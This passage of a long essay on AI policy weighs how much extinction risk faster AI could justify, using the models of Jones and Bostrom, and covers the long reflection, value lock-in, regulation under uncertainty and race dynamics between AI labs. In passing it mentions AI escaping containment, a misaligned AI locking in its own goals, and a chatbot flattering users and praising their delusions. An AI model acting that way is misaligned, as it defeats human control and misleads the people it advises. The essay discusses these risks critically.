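With γ = 2, the highest justifiable risk is 4.9%. It is so low because utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year of life for an average American is worth 6, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually close much of that gap anyway, so even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would justify a risk of no more than 7.1%.

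The highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI not only speeds up growth but also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. Total utility over time, with later years counting for less, is 325 units without AI, 341.7 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and longer lives. The highest acceptable risk is the one that brings the expected total back down to 325, so it is 1 − 325/341.7 for growth alone and 1 − 325/458 with longer lives as well.

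Medicine makes such a difference because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) remarks that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television so much as more years to enjoy what they already have. The paper gives slightly lower limits for the published version of his model, 2% or less for growth alone and about 25% if mortality halves.

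Two people with the same γ could therefore set very different limits because only one of them expects AI to cure cancer.

### People not yet born

A *discount rate* is the rate at which benefits count for less the further they lie in the future. Someone who cares about future generations might use a very low one. A lower rate makes extinction a greater loss, since it would destroy a longer and more valuable future, but in Jones's second model this justifies more caution only if AI does not change the death rate. In that case, for γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. That limit falls towards zero as the weight on the future grows.

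If AI halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and he adds up everyone's utility. He also gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. Twice as many people are then alive at any time, so someone who wants to maximize the total amount of happy life would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

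Hardly anyone makes decisions on that basis, and a person can care deeply about future generations without wanting there to be as many people as possible. In a version of harsimony's model where AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% if every additional person counts fully. If additional people count for less as the population grows, it is 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value falls. Anyone who calls for caution "for the sake of future generations" is assuming some answer to how much additional people count, usually without stating it.

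Concern for the future can favour speed for another reason. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, argue that faster progress leaves humanity less time at each dangerous level of technology and makes people richer, so they are readier to give up some consumption for safety. On their account, the risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. They allow for exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when acceleration itself adds enough danger, and critics of the AI companies think both are happening.

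Selfish people and those who care about future generations have less reason to disagree about spending on safety. Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. The right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and the effect of spending, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending could do little to reduce it.

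With a modest concern for one future generation of the same size, the average rose to 18%. So a purely selfish person and someone with that concern would both usually spend far more on safety than the world does now, even if they disagreed about the right speed.

### Growth without AI, and the option of waiting

Jones's simpler model favors AI in one respect, because in it the economy stops growing when the AI stops. As Bostrom notes, Tom Houlden has extended the model to include growth from other sources and the possibility that a pause makes AI safer.

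The first change weakens the case for taking risks. With γ = 1, a yearly risk of 1% and ordinary growth of 2%, the best running time falls from 40 years to 15 at a discount rate of 4% a year, and to zero at 1%. In the original version, the discount rate made no difference.

Houlden first found that a pause was worthwhile only if the danger fell quickly while it lasted, and even then only for people with low risk aversion or a low discount rate. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code, which had found a local optimum instead of the best choice overall. The corrected code favours a pause in more cases. Such mistakes are easy to miss because nobody has the experience of this situation needed to notice that an answer looks wrong.

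Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. Waiting to learn more is also valuable when a mistake would be irreversible. Bostrom's main subject is how long to wait.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom became known for arguing that existential risk matters above all because of the immense number of people who might live in the future. In his 2026 paper, however, he adopts a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can decline to play.

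His first calculation is very short. The world's average life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when

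(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also treats the thousandth year of life as equal in value to the next one. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, so his later versions give each extra year less value than the one before. He takes the rate from health economics, where a typical γ for years of life is 0.26, far below the 2 or 3 that Jones uses for consumption. Applying a γ of 0.26 to total years of life in the simple calculation lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

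### Why the pause should be short and late

Bostrom's next model adds a more attractive option than launching now or never launching, which is to wait until superintelligence is safer. In this model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people die at a rate of 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying before the benefits arrive.

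By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the danger declines. If the risk is already lower, the best time is now. The following figures come from this formula with an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
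|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done. If it is very slow, most people now alive would die before it made much difference, so it is best to launch at once, even with only a 50% chance of success. Many readers will take that result as a reason to doubt the model's assumptions.

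Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the ideal wait before superintelligence, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries people could gain. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait instead, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

So far safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would go fastest after AGI is built but before it is widely deployed. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it does, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier pace, and finally a long period of little improvement.

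On those assumptions, a year of waiting adds much more safety just after AGI exists than at any other time. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then hold back for some months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it's even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the period when waiting adds the most safety sooner.

He also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is but can keep testing it. Rather than setting a fixed launch date, this decision-maker should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This only helps if the tests are informative and whoever is in charge would actually hold back after a failure.

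The advice to hurry towards AGI depends on a guess about how safety research will go. If researchers could learn most of what they need from today's models, or if AGI could escape control during testing, the late pause would lose much of its advantage. The advice also depends on there being no other way to live longer. Bostrom notes that if people became confident of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, a 50-year delay would be no worse for them than a delay of less than ten years is now. Someone who shares his values but expects more from ordinary medicine should therefore be in much less of a hurry.

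### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs between people even when they agree on the facts, reason correctly and want only to live as long as possible. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 20% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years to live should want to launch after about two years, when the risk is 31%, while someone with sixty years should want to wait nine years, until it is 7%.

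Illness has the same effect as age. Poverty works differently, because a person whose life is hard has less to lose and more to gain from a world of abundance. Jones reaches the same conclusion about poverty by reasoning that extra consumption is worth less to people who already consume more. Many social policies give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which philosophers call a *prioritarian* approach. Bostrom argues that applying this approach to AI would make the best date earlier.

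Some people think that dying at 30 is a tragedy but that living far beyond 70 adds little to a full life. On that view, the young have much to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain, so the best date would be significantly later. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view are really thinking of the pain and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

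His argument about the worst off assumes they would share in the benefits. In his models a successful launch lengthens everybody's life, and in Jones's it raises everybody's consumption. A poor farmer who expected the treatments to go to rich countries first, or never to reach the village, would have much less reason to accept the risk.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves out future people. He acknowledges that an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, can favour very long delays if they reduce existential risk, as he argued in 2003. His two papers illustrate how much values matter here, since he reached opposite conclusions about speed by changing whose interests he counted.

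Even a modest concern for future people changes the result considerably. In the table's case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait for existing people is about nine years, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

Bostrom has replied to critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complicated morality and so worth studying separately. He adds that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any. A government that builds a store to contain nuclear waste for centuries cares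 about future people to some extent.

A related problem is that Bostrom's arithmetic gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. He says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that superintelligence kills. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, yet that plan would at least leave survivors who could have children. Jones's models have the same feature, and he notes that people who consider extinction worse would want lower limits.

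Bostrom has answered that the first calculation was meant to show only that a launch would increase life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks that deliberately killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. Both replies are reasonable, and they imply that life expectancy alone cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable.

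Neither author includes an outcome worse than extinction, such as lock-in under a cruel ruler who could keep people alive for centuries. The medicine that Bostrom hopes for would make that possible. Including such an outcome would lower the acceptable risk in both models, although nobody knows by how much.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom has ignored what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to support his view of what people would accept. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, arguing that old people's love for their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's love for their grandparents. Häggström points out that this leaves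 out people who, like him, care about generations yet to come.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even when the odds favour operating. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison makes this objection hard to avoid, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence risks the lives of people who would have refused.

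Finally, Häggström accuses Bostrom of using memorable phrases that encourage haste while leaving himself room to claim that he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom does write that his analysis implies no particular policy, and his title refers to "existing people". Häggström answers that a writer is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, particularly when the other analysis might come too late. This criticism concerns how a politician or an AI executive might use the paper, and it doesn't dispute the mathematics.

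### A knob that nobody holds

Jones and Bostrom both assume that someone can set the speed of AI and that everyone else will comply. Jones explicitly sets aside the question of how anyone could shut AI down. Bostrom admits that his models treat timing as something one can choose, when in reality no single person or government controls it. He lists more than a dozen ways an attempt to pause could backfire. A ban with an exception for national security might move the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might continue to improve during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly and dangerously when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and on his assumptions billions of people would die as a result.

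The kind of pause Bostrom prefers doesn't require a treaty. A company that reached AGI first could use its lead over competitors to test the system for longer, and the pause would end automatically when one of them caught up. But Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead, while the best pauses in his models often last for months or even a few years. A company that shared his values and wanted to wait two years might have to choose between launching too early and letting a rival launch first.

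## Should reflection come before the most powerful AI?

The decision-makers in Jones's and Bostrom's models know what they value. Real people are often unsure how much future generations count, or whether a life of 1,400 years would be a good one. Some philosophers want humanity to settle such questions before it does anything it cannot undo, an idea known as the long reflection. Its best-known advocates are Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who helped found the effective altruism movement.

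Ord's plan in *The Precipice* has three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. People then work out what kind of future would be best, and they start building it only after that. Ord thinks the middle stage might take centuries or more. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that allows perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested a million.

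During the long reflection, people would mainly have to decide what is ultimately valuable, including whether anything matters besides happiness, whether a bigger population makes a better world, and what humans owe to digital minds. They could carry on with ordinary life and politics in the meantime, but they would have to put off any step that settled the answer in advance. The usual example is spreading to other stars. If star systems turn out to be easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep them forever. Building superintelligence might be another such step, and some people want to prohibit it for that reason.

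MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal among several. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a broader goal, a society "on track for a near-best future" that need not yet know what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career. Such a society would have very little risk of catastrophe, plenty of wealth, ways to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. A government could start on most of this now, which makes viatopia more practical than a reflection lasting a million years. But MacAskill also asks whether to speed AI up to get cures sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom, and his list of features, which he calls provisional, includes some that favour each.

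### How a choice could become permanent

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. They failed because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, their soldiers changed sides or a foreign army invaded. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could remove each of these obstacles and so make such lock-in possible.

MacAskill's main example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. A government with no serious rivals trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to uphold it, then gives it authority over police and military robots. The government keeps copies in several places so that no single attack can destroy the AGI. Because an AI that keeps learning might drift from its original goals, the government periodically reloads the first version to check the later ones. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton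 to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

Other routes don't need a constitution. With the right technology, Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate his personality and filled the Politburo and the army with copies. People who design new minds could also choose what those minds want. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need surveillance, because the population would have been designed to approve of the regime.

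A ruler could start without all this technology. Someone able to hold power for ten years might use that time to develop the means of holding it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the power to fix the future permanently.

The constitution works only if its makers can align an AI almost perfectly and keep it aligned for centuries. If alignment stays as hard as it is now, deliberate lock-in will fail, though a misaligned AI might lock in goals of its own. Sceptics also point out that no regime in history has lasted. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves wildly until it drops into a slot. This analogy shows that upheaval can end, but not that human history is that kind of process.

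### What a delay is worth

Economists have an argument for waiting that doesn't depend on philosophy. It applies when a mistake would be hard to reverse and we can learn more by waiting.

Suppose a new technology is worth 10 a year to a country, and there is a 20% chance that it will turn out to be harmful in the second year. The country would then try to withdraw it, with a 50% chance of failing and losing 150. By the second year everyone knows whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

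| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 if safe (80%) | Year 2 if harmful (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 | 10 | −75 on average | 3 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A country that compared only "now" with "never" would adopt now and gain 3, although waiting a year would have gained it 8. If the country could always withdraw the technology, adopting now would be best, with an expected total of 18. If nobody learned anything during the year of waiting, adopting in year two would be worth −7, so the country would do better to adopt at once.

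Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In the paper's illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the industries that had switched would then be stuck with the new technology, at a yearly cost of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

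The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries switch to the new technology first and the others follow at an accelerating rate. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. By the paper's formula, no industry should switch for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old.

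If the new technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes longer still, almost 60 years. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay hardly reduces it. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

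Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. A regulator could correct this with a tax, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and the model doesn't include extinction. It also concerns the use of a technology rather than its invention, so it applies more directly to AI in hospitals and power stations than to a laboratory's decision to train a superintelligence. Its most important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

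### When only use reveals the harm

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, thought that this kind of learning was rare. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example that fits this *Collingridge dilemma*. Once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models, even if they turn out to damage learning.

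If the dilemma holds, we may learn very little by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that when regulators learn from real-world use, the argument for delay generally becomes an argument for faster adoption, because use reveals the harms sooner.

A small trial can often get around the problem. Suppose that in the example above the country can learn about the technology only by using it, and a tenth of the country tries it in year one. The trial earns 1 and carries an expected loss of 1.5. In year two the country knows the answer, which is worth 8. The total is 7.5, nearly the value of waiting when the country could learn without using the technology. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar policy, in which a regulator either allows a system's immediate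 release or requires a restricted trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

However, a trial is only worth running if keeping it small also keeps the harm small. If a trial in a tenth of the country could cause the full loss of 150, the total would be −6. Trying an AI tutor in ten schools limits the harm, but running a superintelligence on one company's computers may not, since a single escaped copy could be enough for a disaster. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then study it before release assumes that the laboratory can contain it.

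In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn about a technology both from using it and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. This cap guarantees the best worst-case outcome, even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how selfish it is. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A firm may expand more slowly than the cap allows, and in the model this never leaves society worse off.

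Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the long reflection. Philosophers who settled the rights of digital minds before anyone had built one might well get them wrong, and if they waited until a billion were at work, the owners would have a lot to lose from a change in those rights. But some agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the United States and China could promise now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.

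### A world authority, and the cost of delay

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that a long reflection would be worse than the problem it is meant to solve, because it would need a world authority strong enough to stifle change. A single group that left for other stars or redesigned its children could end the reflection for everyone, so the authority would have to watch every laboratory and launch site for centuries. It would also have to decide which inventions might have permanent effects, and nearly any important invention might. The authority could always declare the reflection unfinished, and it would have become the kind of unremovable ruler that the plan was meant to prevent.

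Supporters can answer that a ban on a few acts is much narrower than a ban on change. The Antarctic Treaty has frozen territorial claims in Antarctica since 1961, and a later protocol forbids mining there, with no world government to enforce either. Antarctica is an easy case, though, because few people could make money there. The more a forbidden act is worth, the more force it takes to prevent it, and by most accounts superintelligence would be worth more than anything in history.

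Bostrom's argument about existing people also counts against delay. At the present rate, about six billion people would die in a century of reflection. If AI could have saved them, very few moral discoveries would be worth the wait. But a long reflection doesn't have to postpone medicine, because people could use AI to cure diseases while holding off on settling space.

Curing old age is a harder case because MacAskill counts immortality among the possible causes of lock-in. Death has always eventually removed entrenched rulers. It also removes people with fixed ideas, which the physicist Max Planck suggested is largely why science advances. Letting billions die to allow political change would be monstrous. Term limits would deal with immortal rulers with far less harm, but they would not address the fixed ideas of immortal voters.

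### Would people who reflected agree?

MacAskill and Moorhouse now doubt that the long reflection would end in an answer. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they observe that people today agree on the value of health and wealth, but mainly because both are useful whatever else one wants. Long reflection could widen small differences in people's values, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

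Their main argument covers both leading views about the nature of ethics. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, the truth may be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If morality instead depends on what each person would want after careful thought, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and what sort of mind is best at having them.

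This weakens the comparison with economics. In the two-year example, waiting is worthwhile because everybody learns the same fact. If a thousand years of debate produced only better-defended disagreements, humanity would have gained much less from waiting. It would still have gained something, because many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which reflection can correct.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining. If most people wanted a comfortable, familiar kind of society and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted without either persuading the other. Such bargains need enforceable contracts and protection against threats, and they only work if no single group has already taken everything. This reply therefore relies more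 on institutions than on wisdom.

A different worry is that whoever did the reflecting would impose their values on everyone who came later. If the educated men of 1750 had held a long reflection, few would have thought to invite women. A reflection held today would have its own blind spots, and people now would choose the participants, the rules of debate and the schools that prepared children to take part.

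But every generation shapes the next one, and a generation that settled the galaxy without reflecting first would impose far more on its successors than one that waited. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new people who grow up without too much pressure on their moral views. A reflection that lasted for many generations and left children free to reject its early conclusions would partly answer the objection. But a longer reflection also has greater downsides, and it gives Hanson's world authority more time to become entrenched.

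### Can AI speed up reflection?

If AI could do a century's worth of philosophy in a month, most of the downside of waiting would disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people each running billions of simulated reflections from different starting points to see where their own values lead.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about this problem for many years, fears that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a program either runs or crashes, so developers can train models on millions of right and wrong answers, but nobody has a set of correct answers for ethics. Dai argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that we don't understand what philosophers do when they make progress, which makes it hard to train a machine to do the same or to recognise when it has succeeded. A model that learned from human approval might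 get better at producing arguments that people like, whether or not the arguments were good.

Researchers have measured very little of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But the researchers already knew which side was right, and someone could use the same persuasive skill to spread a conspiracy theory. METR's finding that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments is closer to what Dai had in mind, and it supports him for now.

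MacAskill is more encouraged by his own experience. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he discussed how useful ChatGPT had become for analytic philosophy. But most people who ask a model for moral advice cannot catch its mistakes as a professional philosopher can.

In the 80,000 Hours transcript of that interview, MacAskill worries about the character of these advisers. An AI could tell someone with an ethical dilemma whatever they want to hear, or it could help them think about what they value. He prefers the second kind, as long as it doesn't try to convert anyone to a particular moral theory. One version of ChatGPT agreed with users so readily that it praised them for their delusions. If millions of people had flattering advisers, they would become surer of what they already believed instead of reflecting on it. A few people at a few companies currently decide which kind of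 adviser everyone else gets.

People must also be willing to take good advice. Politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might do the same with AI. They suspect that people today would most often dismiss open-ended reflection on what is good as senseless, doubt that it could change their views, or find the person it would make them unpleasantly alien.

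If people use powerful AI to help them reflect, the AI has to come before the reflection. Some people conclude that humanity should solve alignment and leave everything else to the superintelligence, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. A president or an executive could seize power with the help of much weaker AI, and would then control any wiser system that came later. It therefore seems reasonable to wait for better AI before settling questions about the ultimate good, but not before settling who will control that AI.

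That question is about institutions, and so is much of the long reflection. Ord's first stage requires states to keep the risk of catastrophe low throughout the reflection. During the second, somebody has to stop impatient people from acting early, protect unpopular arguments and give up power at the end. MacAskill's own work has moved toward institutions. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists essays from January 2026 on a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress, an international project to build AGI, and world government. The rule against permanent choices would itself have to last for centuries, and its guardians would need enough power to enforce it against everyone except their successors.

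## Why do others say that institutions are at fault?

Someone who has thought carefully about what is valuable may still have to act before a rival does. Like the bakers who both open on Sundays, AI companies and governments might all prefer caution but still hurry, because each fears that a rival will use any delay to overtake it.

If institutions are at fault, replacing the people in charge would change little. Suppose the board of a leading AI company appoints the most conscientious chief executive it can find. That person still faces the same competitors. If a more reckless company would build the same system six months later, holding back makes nobody safer, so even a conscientious chief executive may decide to carry on.

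The scientists who built the atomic bomb came close to this position. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of work could have settled the matter. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would not wait and would be the only one to have it. Such fear of a reckless rival can keep a race going even when the rival is hesitating. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, left an account suggesting that Hitler had heard of the danger of a runaway reaction and that it may have cooled his interest in the bomb.

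### Devils and fish farmers

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of the argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he wrote that even a nation of devils could found a state if they were intelligent. The commentary *Devils and the State* (2009) explains that he was answering people who thought a republic needed a population of angels. Each devil wants laws that protect it from the others, but would secretly like to be exempt from those laws. The devils therefore need a constitution that sets their selfish aims against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Kant expected good morals to come from a good constitution, rather than the other way round.

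His argument assumes that the devils agree because each needs protection from the rest. A devil who expected to become invincible next year would have no reason to agree, and superintelligence might make its owner invincible.

Kant's devils also need someone to enforce the law, and governments have no one above them to do it. In the introduction to her translation of Kant's *Perpetual Peace*, Mary Campbell Smith writes that treaties between independent nations therefore bind them only until one side has an interest in breaking them. She quotes the philosopher David Ritchie, who thought that nations could reliably prevent war only by ceasing to be independent. Kant did not want that, because he feared that a single world government would become a despotism. He preferred a federation of free states, so his argument is weakest for relations between governments, which is where it matters most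 for the AI dilemma.

The best-known modern version is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks, criticises or fails to enforce either rule. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. Alexander uses the name Moloch, from a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem, for the force that seems to keep such systems going although nobody wants them.

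One of his more realistic examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farmer ran one, they would each make $700 a month. But a farmer who is the only one running a filter pays $300 a month to save $1.

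*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when 95% would be more accurate. In the fish farm example, one filter saves the other farmers $999 between them, so a farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at 30 cents would install it, but one who valued it at five cents would count a total benefit of only $51 and would not.

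Kindness may achieve even less in a race to build AI. The farmer's filter removes a thousandth of the pollution whatever the neighbours do, but a laboratory that stops may remove none of the danger, because another can take its place. Farmers also meet every month and can shun a neighbour who pollutes. But if the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent advantage, the other laboratories will have no later chance to punish whoever cheated.

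### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

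For example, suppose a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, while its rival, with a capability of 0.5, chooses 0.3. Their scores are −0.1 and 0.2. The less able team wins, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others, so a team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

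In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins, and with *n* equal teams it does so with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

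or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness. A higher μ makes them more careful, because ability then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The risks below come from their formulas with μ = 1, where the largest possible gap in capability matters exactly as much as the gap between full precautions and none.

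| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's strength, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is moderate and ability matters little, it is safer for teams to know every team's strength than to know only their own.

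Adding teams does not always increase the risk either. When μ = 4, *e* = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The effect of information complicates treaty design. An inspector who published each laboratory's progress might reassure the parties that nobody was cheating, but might also show the leader how close the others were. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

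The model also passes the agreement test. In the table's second row, two sworn enemies each have a 25% chance of building an AI that works. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance. Both would therefore be better off signing a pact to do so, even if they still hated each other, and all they lack is a way to make sure both keep it.

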